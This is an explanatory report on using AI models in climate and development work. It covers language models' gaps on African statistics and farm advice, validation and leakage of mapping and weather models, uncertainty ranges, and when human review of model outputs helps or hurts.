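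Aiken and colleagues reached a different conclusion for an aid programme in Togo with a fixed budget of $4 million. Dividing the money equally among the 154,238 people registered would have given each about $26. Every selection method they tested did more good than equal payments, provided the programme chose a suitable number of recipients and payment size. Their calculation assumes that an extra dollar is worth more to a poorer person, so even an inaccurate method can do more good than paying everyone the same.

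The disagreement is therefore partly about whether the budget can grow. If Jordan can finance payments to every child, it doesn't need to guess which parents are poor. But a government with $26 per person in an emergency still has to choose between making many tiny payments and making fewer that are large enough to help.

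## Can language models advise on climate and development?

A flood model or a poverty model makes one kind of prediction, which researchers can check against a river gauge or a household survey. Farmers and officials also ask open questions of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models learn by predicting the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. They can explain a crop disease or summarise a climate report, but what they learn depends on what people have written down, how often, and in which languages.

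A farming practice that parents teach their children in the field may never be written down, and so may be missing from a model's training data. Training also stops at some date, so a model that finished training in 2025 can't have learned about a pesticide ban from 2026. A model writes as fluently about a district in Chad as about Paris, so the wording gives little sign of how much evidence supports an answer.

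### Missing facts and missing languages

When a model gets a fact about Africa wrong, it may have trouble with the language of the question or may never have learned the fact. In *NaijaFacts*, Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026) separated these causes by putting 100 questions about population and health statistics to eight models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6. They asked each question about three countries, in English and in four languages spoken in Nigeria.

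| Country in the question | Average accuracy in English | Average accuracy in Yoruba |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 27% |
| United Kingdom | 49% | 28% |
| Nigeria | 20% | 11% |

The three strongest models scored 66–79% on questions about the UK and US in English but only 28–29% on questions about Nigeria. Letting the models answer in English when the question was in a Nigerian language barely changed the scores, so the models lacked most of the Nigerian facts. Language still matters when a model has the fact. Scores on the UK and US questions fell when they were asked in Nigerian languages, though only slightly for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6.

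Timing may explain part of the gap. Of the 100 Nigerian answers, 81 come from a survey whose final report appeared in 2025, perhaps too late for some models' training. Afolabi and colleagues doubt this because the models did no better on questions about Nigeria's 2006 census, but there were only three such questions. They suspect that models learn poorly from tables in PDF reports, even when the reports are public.

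They also tested Claude Opus 5 in English on all 54 African countries. It correctly answered 98% of questions about politics and 96% of those about culture, but only 26% of those about official statistics. An official who tested the model with questions about presidents and capitals would see almost no mistakes, and might then trust it on official statistics such as child mortality.

Earlier models had similar gaps. According to *BRoverbs* (2025), WorldBench, a 2024 benchmark that tests models on World Bank statistics, found notably higher error rates for poorer countries, particularly in sub-Saharan Africa. *TiEBe* (2025) tested nine models on notable events and found a rank correlation of 0.73 between a country's GDP and the models' accuracy. In *ListQA* (2026), models of every family and size did worst on questions about Africa and Asia. Those continents hardly affect the overall score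 because 78% of the questions are about North America.

Local climate is another weak point. Kuznetsov, Grassi and colleagues (2025), in *Climate Knowledge in Large Language Models*, asked models for the average July temperature at 15,395 places on land. GPT-5, since superseded, had a typical error of 1.9°C below 500 metres and more than 11°C above 2,500 metres, where its estimates were usually too warm. Some of that error may come from the test itself, which named the nearest town, because mountain towns are often in valleys that are warmer than the places being tested.

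GPT-5 also estimated that land had warmed by 0.96°C on average between 1950–1974 and 2000–2024, close to the 1.05°C in ERA5. But its estimates for individual places had almost no correlation with how much each had warmed, so they would have been of almost no use to a planner trying to identify the districts that had warmed most.

### Giving the model something to read

Developers can supply missing facts through retrieval, which means searching a library of documents and giving the model relevant passages to answer from. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes five services that do this in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. In the paper's example, the rains are late and a farmer in Embu County, Kenya, phones to ask in Swahili when to plant beans.

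1. One model turns her speech into text and another translates it into English.
2. The service identifies the question as one about beans that depends on the weather, and requests a local forecast.
3. It searches its library for relevant passages, such as a planting calendar for beans in Kenya.
4. A language model writes an answer from the forecast and the passages.
5. The service translates the answer into Swahili and reads it to her, 5 to 8 seconds after her question.

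Retrieval can provide information that the model didn't learn in training, such as news of last month's pesticide ban or figures from a table. It also lets the service choose its sources and show them to whoever checks the answer. Afolabi and colleagues recommend retrieval for African statistics.

A language model can't retrieve a document that nobody has written or added to its library. Most of the services that Collis and colleagues describe drew on dozens of sources, and some on more than 100, but the manuals often lacked important crops or practical local advice. If the library has no planting calendar for Embu, the model may use one from a wetter county and give an Embu farmer the wrong planting date.

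The search can also pick the wrong passage. In one Hindi service, speech recognition mistranscribed "mushroom", the translation turned it into "mosquitoes", and the service looked up the wrong subject. Translation models also confused some spellings of the Hindi word for paddy with a word for money. *Where Does Retrieval Fail?* (2026) tested searches of 284 Bengali farming documents with 1,000 queries and found that average scores hid failures on particular styles of language and scripts. A service that handles the formal Bengali of its manuals well could therefore still do badly on questions written the way farmers type.

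Even when the search finds the right page, the model may misread it, for example by taking a dose from the row for a different crop. *Fine-Tuning General-Purpose Large Language Models for Agricultural Applications* (2026) therefore recommends separate checks on whether the search finds the evidence, how it ranks it, and whether the citations are good. Small failures at each step add up. If the library covers 90% of questions, the search finds the right passage for 90% of those, and the model reads 95% of those passages correctly, only 77% of questions would get an answer based on the right evidence.

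### How much pesticide?

Correct advice can depend on facts about the particular farm, such as which product the farmer has bought. Suppose a farmer asks how much insecticide to spray on 0.2 hectares of tomatoes, and the official manual recommends 100 grams of active ingredient per hectare. He needs 20 grams, which is 100 ml of a product containing 200 grams per litre, or 40 ml of a stronger one containing 500 grams per litre. If he has the stronger product but the chatbot assumes the weaker one, it will tell him to use 100 ml and he will spray two and a half times the recommended dose, even though the manual was right and the model read it correctly.

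| What the service needs to know | Where it can find out |
|---|---|
| Which pest is on the plants | The farmer's description or photo |
| Whether the product is legal for tomatoes | The national pesticide register |
| How concentrated the product is | The label on his bottle |
| How large the field is | The farmer |
| Whether he can safely harvest in time | The farmer's harvest date and the waiting period on the label |
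| Whether rain will wash the spray off | A local forecast |

A larger library would help with the register but would not include the size of his field, so the service has to ask him or decline to give a dose. *KrishokChat* (2026), a set of test questions built from Bangladeshi government publications, includes cases where the system should refuse or ask for more information.

A language model can do well when it has local data. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Can AI Improve Farm Decision-Making?* describes a competition in which researchers gave ChatGPT-4o a plot's soil conditions, weather and past results and followed its decisions for the season. The plot's yield was in the top third. But this was only one plot, and few small farms in Kenya or Bihar have such records.

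### Checking FarmerChat's answers

FarmerChat, an app from the non-profit Digital Green, answers farmers' questions by text, voice and photo. Rural 21's *Testing AI advisory services* reports that over a million farmers use it, mostly to ask about pests, fertiliser, crop care, weather, livestock and prices.

Digital Green employs farming experts to rate answers and rewrite them with local details, such as approved pesticides and planting dates for Bihar. Two experts independently score a fifth of the answers, and a senior agronomist settles disagreements. In *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory*, Singh, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) split the rewritten answers into single facts, about nine per answer, and checked how many each AI model included.

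GPT-4o Mini, a small model that OpenAI has since replaced, included 26% of the facts in the experts' answers. After further training on expert answers, it included 50%, so it still left out four or five facts from a typical answer. The share of its statements that matched those facts fell from 64% to 53%. An unmatched statement isn't necessarily wrong, because the experts may not have thought to include it.

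Contradictions are closer to an error rate. The original models contradicted the experts on 3.2% of 200 pesticide questions. The retrained models, with a second step that rewrote their answers for farmers, did so on 1.4%. That is about six cases versus three, so the difference could easily be chance. The true rate for the retrained models could be from about 0.3% to 4%. Doses more than twice the recommended amount appeared at most twice in any version.

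The models did worst on questions whose answers depend most on local conditions. On a combined score for completeness and accuracy, retrained GPT-4o Mini averaged 61% on questions about irrigation, 45% on when to harvest, and 23% on when to harvest vegetables. The right harvest date depends on the variety, the weather and the market.

All these figures come from a test set. The live service has relied on retrieval, which this study did not test, so its error rate with real farmers is unknown. The study also compared the models only with each other. Kenya has about one extension officer (a government farm adviser) for every 1,000 farmers, so for many people the alternative to FarmerChat is a neighbour, a pesticide seller or nobody. A fair comparison would put the same questions to the people farmers would otherwise ask. It would also have to consider that a chatbot can repeat a wrong dose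 to everyone who asks, well beyond the one district an officer's mistake would affect.

### Do farmers do better with a chatbot?

Farmers seem to like these services. Digital Green's *Cultivating the Future* (2026) cites a survey in which 70% of farmers said they had applied FarmerChat's advice within 30 days, though that figure would include farmers who applied the wrong dose. In a separate survey of more than 800 users of the five services in Kenya and Bihar, a third said the information was not easy to understand. Of those who hadn't used the advice, half said they lacked the money or couldn't get the supplies. The people surveyed were unusually well educated, with 30% reporting higher education.

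Randomised trials of FarmerChat have begun, but none has reported results. Abate (2025) registered a trial in 600 villages in Nakuru County, Kenya. Farmers in half of the villages get the app, and researchers will compare farming knowledge, practices, yields and income over two seasons. The trial runs until March 2027. Another trial, *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia*, covers 317 villages and continues until the end of 2027.

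Older digital advice services for farmers give some reason for optimism. The Devex opinion article *Customized digital advice can help farmers adapt and thrive* cites more than 15 randomised trials and an analysis that found such services raise yields overall, though some text-message and video programmes had little effect. These services mostly sent advice that people had prepared in advance. A chatbot writes a new answer to each question, which can make the advice more relevant, but nobody checks it before the farmer reads it.

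### Summarising evidence and recommending a policy

The evidence for trusting a language model's answer is much stronger when an official asks what researchers know about drought-tolerant seed than when they ask whether the government should subsidise it.

*CLINB* (Huebscher, Mach and colleagues, 2025) tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on real users' questions about climate change, without web search. Experts, mostly PhD students and postdoctoral researchers, compared the models' answers with "hybrid" answers that people had edited with help from a weaker AI. The experts rated GPT-5, o3, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro above the hybrid answers for knowledge, but overall they preferred the hybrid answers to GPT-5's, which had no images. Senior scientists who reviewed 72 disputed comparisons leaned towards GPT-5, but with a wide margin of error.

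The models' references were much less reliable, with 10–25% invented. At that rate, a briefing with 12 references would include one to three invented sources. Staff can find these by opening each link, but they also need to check that the real sources support the claims. Newer models with web search may invent fewer references, but Huebscher and colleagues had not yet tested this.

Retrieval from trusted reports should also help, and climate chatbots such as ChatClimate already draw their answers from reports by the IPCC, the UN's climate panel. Mozaffari and colleagues warn that such systems can reproduce the geographic and language imbalances of their sources. If researchers have studied a seed mainly in Kenya, an accurate summary may contain little that applies to Chad.

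Recommending a policy takes more than summarising the evidence. Suppose a ministry has $10 million to spend on either drought-tolerant seed or wells. A model can describe the trials of each, but to choose between them the ministry also has to know which districts are drying fastest, what a well costs there and whether seed reaches remote villages before planting. Models often lack local facts like these. The ministry must also decide how much to prioritise helping the poorest farmers over maximising the total harvest, which is a political choice that training data can't settle.

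*CLINB* measured the quality of written answers, not what happens when a government follows them. The results support using a model to draft a summary that staff check against its sources, or to list options and objections that staff may have missed, but not funding the wells because the model recommended them. A ministry that wants a recommendation anyway should give the model its own local figures and ask how the advice would change if each figure were wrong.

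## Can validation show when a model should not be used?

Developers usually test a model on examples they kept out of its training. This test can be misleading for maps. If developers pick the test places at random, most will have a near neighbour in the training data, and the model can do well just by copying that neighbour's value. A good result is then weak evidence that the map is accurate in places where nobody has taken measurements, which is often where governments need it.

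Suppose researchers want to map forest biomass, the weight of the trees on each hectare, and have measured plots in clusters of ten. The cluster averages vary with a standard deviation of 100 tonnes per hectare, and plots vary around their cluster's average with a standard deviation of 50. A crude model predicts each test plot from the other nine in its cluster. It uses no information about trees, yet it explains 78% of the variation:

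1 − 50² × (1 + 1/9) / (100² + 50²) = 0.78

In a forest without any plots, the same model can only predict the national average, which explains none of the variation.

Real models can copy in less obvious ways. Rainfall and elevation change gradually, so together they almost identify a location, and a flexible model can use them to copy values from the nearest plots. *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models* (Ploton, Mortier and colleagues, 2020) tested a model trained on satellite and environmental data and an inventory of 11.8 million trees in central Africa. When the test plots were held back at random, the model seemed to explain more than half of the variation in biomass. Under spatial validation, which keeps the training plots well away from the test plots, it explained almost none. A map made with such a model would have given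 a ministry almost no help in deciding which unsurveyed forests to protect for their carbon.

### When spatial validation is too harsh

Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) objected in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy* that spatial validation can be too pessimistic. Cross-validation repeats a test several times, holding back a different part of the data each time. The spatial version tests a model only far from its training data, but much of a map may lie close to that data. If 70% of the forest in the invented country is near a cluster and 30% is far from any, the crude model explains about 54% of the variation across the whole map. The random test gave 78% and the spatial test gave zero, so both were far off.

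An official choosing between two national maps needs to know each map's average error across the country, while an official deciding about a single unsurveyed forest needs to know the error far from any survey plot. The best way to estimate the average error is to measure places chosen at random from the whole map, which requires no assumption about how much neighbouring places resemble each other.

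Such samples are rare even in rich countries. *Europe-wide maps of biomass density based on satellite remote sensing data* explains that researchers typically check large maps with whatever measurements they can find, because national forest inventories use different methods and mostly restrict access to their data. The team checked its maps of timber volume with field data from four sites, in Catalonia, Finland and Romania. It could not validate its maps of below-ground biomass because it had no field data for them.

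| What the user needs to know | Which cases to hold back |
|---|---|
| The map's average accuracy across the country | Randomly chosen places from the whole country, measured for the test |
| Its accuracy in districts without measurements | Whole districts, about as far from the training data as the unmeasured ones |
| Whether the model will work next year | The most recent years, after training on earlier ones |
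| Whether it can forecast a storm stronger than any on record | Every strong storm of that kind, wherever it happened |

Validation can understate or overstate a flood model's accuracy, depending on how far the test gauges are from the training gauges. Holding back every river gauge in Africa underestimates how well the model would work on an African river 50 km from a gauge, while holding back single gauges overestimates how well it would work in a country that has none.

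### How test answers leak into training

Copying from neighbours is one form of data leakage, in which information about the test cases reaches the model before the test. Leakage also occurs across time in weather records, because this afternoon's weather resembles this morning's. Researchers therefore usually test weather models on years after the training data end.

It is easy to get the training and test dates wrong when comparing several models on the same test. One of the eight models in AIMIP had trained on part of the test period. In *Reviewer Comments on “AIMIP Phase 1”*, a reviewer asked Henn and colleagues to list every model's training, tuning and test periods in one table and to mark the exceptions in the figures. Biegert and colleagues acknowledge a milder problem in their comparison of models on record-breaking weather. They defined records by the years up to 2017, but Aurora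 had also trained on 2018–2020, so its training data included some weather that counted as record-breaking. They doubt that this changed their conclusions, because GraphCast had also trained on later data.

Developers can leak information from the test data without training on it, by using test scores to tune a model. Suppose they build 50 equally good versions of a model, whose test scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points. The version with the highest score will look about 4.5 points better than it really is. Developers can avoid this error by choosing the version on one set of years and testing it once on another.

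Even a test set drawn entirely from after the training period may include few of the cases that matter. *Scalable Uncertainty Quantification for Extreme Weather Forecasting via Empirical Neural Tangent Kernels* (2026) tests uncertainty estimates for four AI weather models on disasters from 2021, after the training data of all four ended. The list of disasters is nearly complete for that year, with 136 floods, 63 storms and five droughts, but it has only two entries for extreme temperature, both from the June heatwave in the Pacific Northwest. A method could fail on heat and still do well overall. Many of the disasters also overlapped in time, so the 206 entries provide only 100 separate starting dates.

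### Measuring how unfamiliar a new case is

A test can also help to mark out where its own result applies. Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space*, proposed calculating an "area of applicability" for each map, using a dissimilarity index:

index = distance from the new case to its nearest training case / average distance among training cases

The distance measures how much the cases' inputs, such as rainfall and elevation, differ, not how far apart the cases are on a map. Suppose researchers rescale both inputs so that one unit is one standard deviation. A new forest differs from the most similar training plot by 1.8 units of rainfall and 2.4 of elevation, so its distance is √(1.8² + 2.4²) = 3.0. If the average distance among the training plots is 2.0, the index is 3.0 / 2.0 = 1.5.

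To set a threshold, the researchers calculate the index for every training plot as if that plot were new, then find the range that holds the middle half of the values. The usual rule, which *waywiser* (2023) describes, is to add 1.5 times the width of that range to its upper end. If the middle half runs from 0.15 to 0.33, the threshold is 0.33 + 1.5 × 0.18 = 0.60. The new forest has an index of 1.5, so it is far outside the area of applicability. The model still gives an estimate for it, but the model's test error no longer indicates how wrong that estimate may be.

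A forest just inside the threshold may resemble only one unusual training plot. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) therefore describes another measure that counts how many training plots are within the threshold distance of the forest.

The threshold also depends on the kind of test. When researchers calculate the index for a training plot, they compare it only with plots from other test groups. If they formed the groups at random, the most similar plot is often nearby, so the threshold is low and the area covers only the plots' surroundings. Grouping neighbouring plots together raises the threshold and enlarges the area. Meyer and Pebesma illustrate this with 500 training points clustered around 50 locations. Each test's error applies to the area calculated from that test. A mapmaker could publish both areas with their errors, which would partly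 reconcile Ploton with Wadoux.

The index detects unfamiliar inputs, but not changes in how inputs relate to outcomes. On a newly dammed river, for example, a storm just like one in the training data would have an index of zero, no matter how much of the water the reservoir held back. In a poverty model, the index would also miss the change if richer people moved their calls to WhatsApp and their phone records started to look like those of poorer people in the old survey.

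Nath (2026), in *More extreme weather is coming*, wants forecasting tools to alert experts automatically when the atmosphere differs greatly from anything in the training data. In live weather forecasting, it is hard to decide which features to compare. An alert based only on low pressure would have missed the strong cyclones that were new to FourCastNet, but if it compared millions of values across the globe, every day would look new. Developers would have to choose a few features that matter for each hazard, such as pressure, wind and moisture near the centre of a cyclone, and then check that the alert comes before bad forecasts more often than before good ones.

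### Error ranges and what they assume

Ensembles are the usual way to express uncertainty in weather forecasts, but their members have normally learned from the same data. All five models that Sun and colleagues trained without strong cyclones greatly underestimated Hurricane Lee's strength, so their agreement would have given forecasters false confidence. Disagreement among members can show how uncertain tomorrow's weather is given what they have learned, but it can't reveal a process that none of them has learned.

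Conformal prediction turns any model's past errors into a range with a stated chance of containing the true value. Suppose a city wants a 90% range for tomorrow's highest temperature. Its forecasters take 99 days that the model did not train on and sort the model's errors on those days from smallest to largest. If the 90th error is 2.5°C, they publish a range from 2.5°C below the model's forecast for tomorrow to 2.5°C above it.

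If tomorrow comes from the same conditions as the 99 days, the model's error for tomorrow is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the errors are ranked by size. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the range contains the true temperature. This is true however the model works and however accurate it is, but a bad model gets a wide range.

But the 90% is an average over all days. Over 1,000 days, the ranges can miss 100 times, and those misses could include the 20 most dangerous days. The city could ask for a separate range for dangerous heat, calculated only from past days with such heat. But with nine such days, the method can guarantee at most 90%, and only if the largest of the nine errors sets the range. A 95% guarantee would require at least 19 such days.

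Climate change undermines the assumption that tomorrow's conditions will be like those of the past. Suppose a model used to be right on average but now forecasts 1°C too cool, because the city has warmed beyond its training data. If the errors follow a bell curve with the same spread as before, the published range contains the actual temperature on about 83% of days instead of 90%. Days hotter than the top of the range, when heat is most likely to kill people, rise from 5% to 16% of all days, while days colder than the bottom become rarer.

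Forecasters can correct much of this by recalculating the range from recent days, but the designer of a dam for the 2070s can't. An aid agency can recalculate its model's error limits, but only by paying for another survey.

### Setting extreme events aside

Nath's group at the University of Oxford proposes withholding an agreed set of "iconic" extreme events from training and using them to test how models handle unprecedented weather. Her examples include the Great Storm of 1987 in southern England and Hurricane Sandy, which hit New York in 2012. An event would qualify if it broke a record or was highly unusual, for instance in its rainfall or path, regardless of how well forecasters had predicted it. This rule is sensible because a list of famous forecasting failures would make the older models look worse than they are.

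Researchers have begun to share test cases. *Extreme Weather Bench* (2026), whose contributors include the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, provides a standard set of high-impact events for comparing AI and physics-based models. However, a model may have trained on the same events it is tested on, an overlap that Nath's proposal would rule out.

Her proposal would remove more than the events themselves, because a global weather model learns from the whole world at once. Leaving out Hurricane Sandy also means leaving out that week's weather in India. This loss is small, since removing ten days for each of 50 events would take out about 3% of the record since 1979. The larger problem is that a hurricane centre would not want to use a live model trained without the most instructive storms in history. Developers could test a version trained without the events and then release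 another trained on everything. The released version would probably forecast at least as well, but nobody could test it fairly on those events.

Withholding one famous storm may also prove little if similar storms remain in the training data. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* describes a stricter test of StormGen, an AI model that generates realistic rainstorms. The researchers removed all 96 storm windows with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity, including Hurricane Harvey, from the training data. The model then generated 32 versions of each withheld storm from its initial rainfall. To help expose copying, the researchers measured how close each generated storm was to the nearest one in the training data. But they set the model to generate an extreme storm each time. The test can therefore show whether StormGen can produce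 such rain on request, but not whether it would predict that a storm was about to become extreme. In *Can AI Weather Models Extrapolate Extremes*, Dewettinck, Van den Bleeken and colleagues (2026) describe another controlled test of whether AI weather models can forecast heavy rain unlike any in their training data.

Enforcement would be difficult because the weather of 1987 and 2012 is public. Unless a company publishes its training code and data, outsiders can't confirm that it left those dates out. Even a developer who follows the rule can keep adjusting a model until it does well on the list, which would gradually make the test part of the training.

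Results from a short list also depend heavily on luck. If one model catches 20 of 30 withheld events and another catches 17, the difference could easily be chance. To avoid the forecaster's dilemma, the organisers would need to include days when a disaster seemed likely but never came. They would also have to agree beforehand on how to score the models.

Nath wants the list to represent the whole world, but the available records don't cover all of it well. She mentions the Arba'at Dam in eastern Sudan, whose collapse in 2024 destroyed 20 villages. That flood belongs on the list more than another well-measured Atlantic hurricane does. But if few gauges recorded the rain, researchers may not know what the correct forecast would have been.

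### After a model goes live

Future weather is the only test that no developer can have trained on. In August 2026, US government forecasters gave a 69% chance that the El Niño then developing would be stronger than any since 1950, according to Nath. If it is, AI weather models will be making forecasts from ocean temperatures unlike those in their training data. Weather services that save every forecast can check within months how accurate the models were.

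Forecasters at Germany's weather service, DWD, compared its AI model AICON with other models almost every day before it went into operation. According to *AICON* (2026), they judged it very similar in quality to DWD's physics-based model, and better at forecasting rain along weather fronts than showers and thunderstorms. DWD also ran numerical tests, but the forecasters gave opinions rather than scores. They looked mainly at forecasts for Germany and Central Europe up to three days ahead, so their approval is not evidence of how AICON performs in West Africa or a week ahead.

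The US National Hurricane Center waited until 2026, its second season with AI models, to add Google DeepMind's model to some of the model blends that guide its forecasters, according to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). Dan Brown, who heads the center's operations, said individual models can "wildly flip" a storm's track or strength from one run to the next. Such jumps are a useful early warning because forecasters can see them without waiting for the storm to arrive, but a steady forecast can still be wrong.

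How soon monitoring can detect a failure depends on how often the event happens. Suppose a flood model normally misses 20% of floods, and a new dam upstream raises that to 50%. The agency decides to investigate if the model misses at least five floods out of ten. This rule would cause a false alarm only 3% of the time, but it would have a 38% chance of overlooking the problem caused by the dam. On a river that floods once a year, the agency would also have to wait ten years for the result. Combining 100 rivers would provide enough floods in a single season, but a failure on one river would barely change the overall miss rate. The agency should group rivers where the model is likely to fail for the same reason, such as those below new dams.

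A weather service can count its misses because rain falls whether or not anyone acts on the forecast. An aid agency needs a survey to count the poor families its model rejected, and it has to set aside money for that survey before the programme starts.

Monitoring should also cover changes to the system itself. The error rates that Singh and colleagues found for GPT-4o Mini may not hold for its successor, so a farm advice service that switches models should test the new one on the same questions. A weather centre should also retest its AI model after upgrading the physics-based system that supplies the starting conditions, because the upgrade changes the AI model's inputs even if the model itself is unchanged.

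## Does human oversight catch the errors?

Monitoring reveals a faulty model only after it has made mistakes. Many agencies therefore want a person to check its outputs before they take effect, such as by having an official approve a list of aid recipients. The check helps only if the person can tell which outputs are wrong.

To catch a model's errors, a reviewer usually needs information that the model lacks. An official in Togo who saw only a subscriber's phone score could not have known it was wrong, but a neighbour might have known that the family's harvest had failed. The reviewer also needs the skill to interpret the information, enough time to consider it, and the authority to override the model. A social worker who knows the families well but has two minutes for each file will probably approve most of the model's decisions.

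Even a well-informed reviewer sometimes overrides a correct output. Let e be the share of outputs that are wrong, c the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and r the share of right outputs that the reviewer wrongly reverses. Review reduces the number of errors only if

c × e > r × (1 − e)

Suppose a model makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions about aid and 50 are wrong. A human reviewer corrects 40% of the wrong ones, which is 20, and reverses 4% of the 950 right ones, which is 38. That leaves 30 old errors and adds 38 new ones, so the total rises from 50 to 68, even though the reviewer can point to 20 families whose wrong decisions were corrected.

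The same reviewer would reduce the errors of a worse model. If 200 of the 1,000 decisions were wrong, the reviewer would correct 80 and wrongly reverse 32, leaving 152 errors. This reviewer reduces errors only when more than about 9% of the model's decisions are wrong. As a model gets better, a reviewer who doesn't improve with it can start to add more errors than they remove.

Some errors also matter more than others. If the 20 corrections all restored aid to poor families, and the 38 mistaken reversals all gave aid to families just above the cutoff, the review would be worthwhile to anyone who thinks wrongly refusing a family is at least twice as bad as wrongly paying one. An agency that can afford the extra payments could get closer to this outcome by letting reviewers add families but not remove them.

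An agency can measure c and r by adding cases with known answers to the reviewer's queue, such as households that surveyors have just visited. It needs many of these cases to tell whether r is low enough. In the first example, r has to stay below 2.1%, but four wrong reversals in 100 test cases would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 10%.

### Too much trust and too little

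Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two forms of it. An omission error is a failure to act because the system raised no alarm, as when a forecaster overlooks rising river gauge readings because the model shows no flood. A commission error is acting on a wrong recommendation, as when an official removes a widow from a grain programme because of a mistaken database match. Earlier studies found that complex tasks and time pressure increase automation bias, while having to answer to others for a decision reduces it.

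The opposite mistake is algorithm aversion, in which people ignore a system after seeing it err, even when it is more accurate than they are.

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) collects evidence that people overseeing algorithms both trust them too much and override them badly. Police in London who supervised a live facial recognition system judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were. Judges in several parts of the United States often override risk scores, frequently to detain people the tool recommended releasing. Training people to verify a system's output does not eliminate automation bias, and explanations can make them trust wrong recommendations more.

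Green concludes that most research suggests people cannot reliably supervise algorithms. Much of his evidence comes from courts and policing, where feedback is poor. A judge who detains someone never learns what that person would have done if released. Officials who refuse aid to a family likewise rarely find out how it managed. Weather forecasters, however, learn within days whether they were right to overrule a model.

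### People and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how well people and AI did separately and together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

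The result depended on who was better to begin with. Where people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was more accurate, adding people made the results worse than the AI's own by 0.54. Two tasks from one of the studies, which used the same design and equally accurate AI, show the difference:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
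|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% correct | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to distrust the AI. Telling people how confident the AI was, or why it gave its answer, made no significant difference on average. In more than 95% of the systems, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned people and the AI separate parts of the work in advance. Their average result was positive, but it could easily have been due to chance.

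These experiments resemble aid selection only loosely. Researchers mostly ran them on their own platforms, with participants who included doctors, students and online workers, and the results varied widely. An agency in a new district also may not know whether its staff or its model is more accurate, so it can't just choose the better one. But the findings are a reason not to ask officials to second-guess a poverty score using the same data the model used. An official who visits the household is doing a different task, with information the model didn't have.

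### Screeners who resisted wrong scores

The study by De-Arteaga and colleagues is closer to aid selection, because it examined trained public employees making real decisions. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, a model has given them a risk score from 1 to 20 for most calls. A technical fault made the system show some wrong scores, and nobody noticed at first. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions on 11,802 referrals.

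The screeners often noticed danger that the displayed score had underestimated. When the score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the cases in which it should have been higher, and around 30% of the others. More than half of the underestimated cases they investigated led the county to provide services to the family, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases in that range.

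Screeners were less successful with scores that were too high. The system labelled the riskiest calls "mandatory", and a screener needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate one. Screeners investigated 66% of all calls with this label and 57% of those that should not have had it. They showed some ability to spot false labels but still investigated most of those calls. Some of these families may have needed an investigation anyway, because the model had no information about what the caller had said.

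Three things probably helped the screeners. They could hear the caller's account, they could look up the county's original records, which the fault had not affected, and they had learned the job before the model arrived. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied past decisions instead of running an experiment, so they could not test which of these mattered. They also ask whether staff who had always worked with the model would do as well.

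Kazakhstan's local officials, who make the final decision on aid and sometimes check a family's living conditions, may be able to catch errors in a similar way. An official who approves phone-based scores from a distant office can't check those conditions. Some errors can be found only by visiting, because no record shows them, as when a family is hungry but still owns a television.

### What forecasters add to the models

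Weather services have compared human forecasts with models for decades. *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center* (Novak, Bailey and colleagues, 2014) examined a US centre whose forecasters predict heavy rain. When predicting an inch or more of rain for the next day, the forecasters scored 20–40% better than two American physics-based models and 5–15% better than the European one. At its rate of improvement, one of the American models would have needed about 13 years to catch up.

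But the forecasters did not beat an automatic product that combined many models and corrected their usual biases, even for falls of three inches. Statistical methods could therefore also supply part of what the forecasters added to a single model.

In *Quantifying the added value of human forecaster discussions*, Azizi, Tam and colleagues (2026) gave a machine-learning model 13 numerical measurements along with the written discussions that National Hurricane Center forecasters publish about each storm. Adding the text reduced the average error in day-ahead wind forecasts from 9.89 to 8.90 knots for storms in 2022 and 2023. This does not prove that human judgement made the difference, because the text may simply contain more and newer data. The forecasters had seen many other models, and they published their discussions at least three hours after the time of the measurements.

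Forecasters at the NHC have been better than the available models at predicting rapid intensification, when a storm's winds increase by at least 30 knots in a day. In the NHC's own results for 2023–2025, reported by Cangialosi and colleagues, the official forecasts caught a larger share of these episodes than the models did. They also scored higher on a measure that divides correct forecasts by the total of correct forecasts, misses and false alarms. But AI models entered live use only in 2025, so the comparison is weak evidence that forecasters still outperform the newest AI models.

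Google DeepMind's AI model predicted storm tracks more accurately than the official forecast in 2026, according to preliminary figures up to 6 September in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). Its track errors were as much as 30% lower for forecasts five days ahead, but the two were about equally accurate on wind strength. NHC forecasters had the AI's tracks available and still produced less accurate ones on average, which fits the pattern Vaccaro found when the AI outperforms the human.

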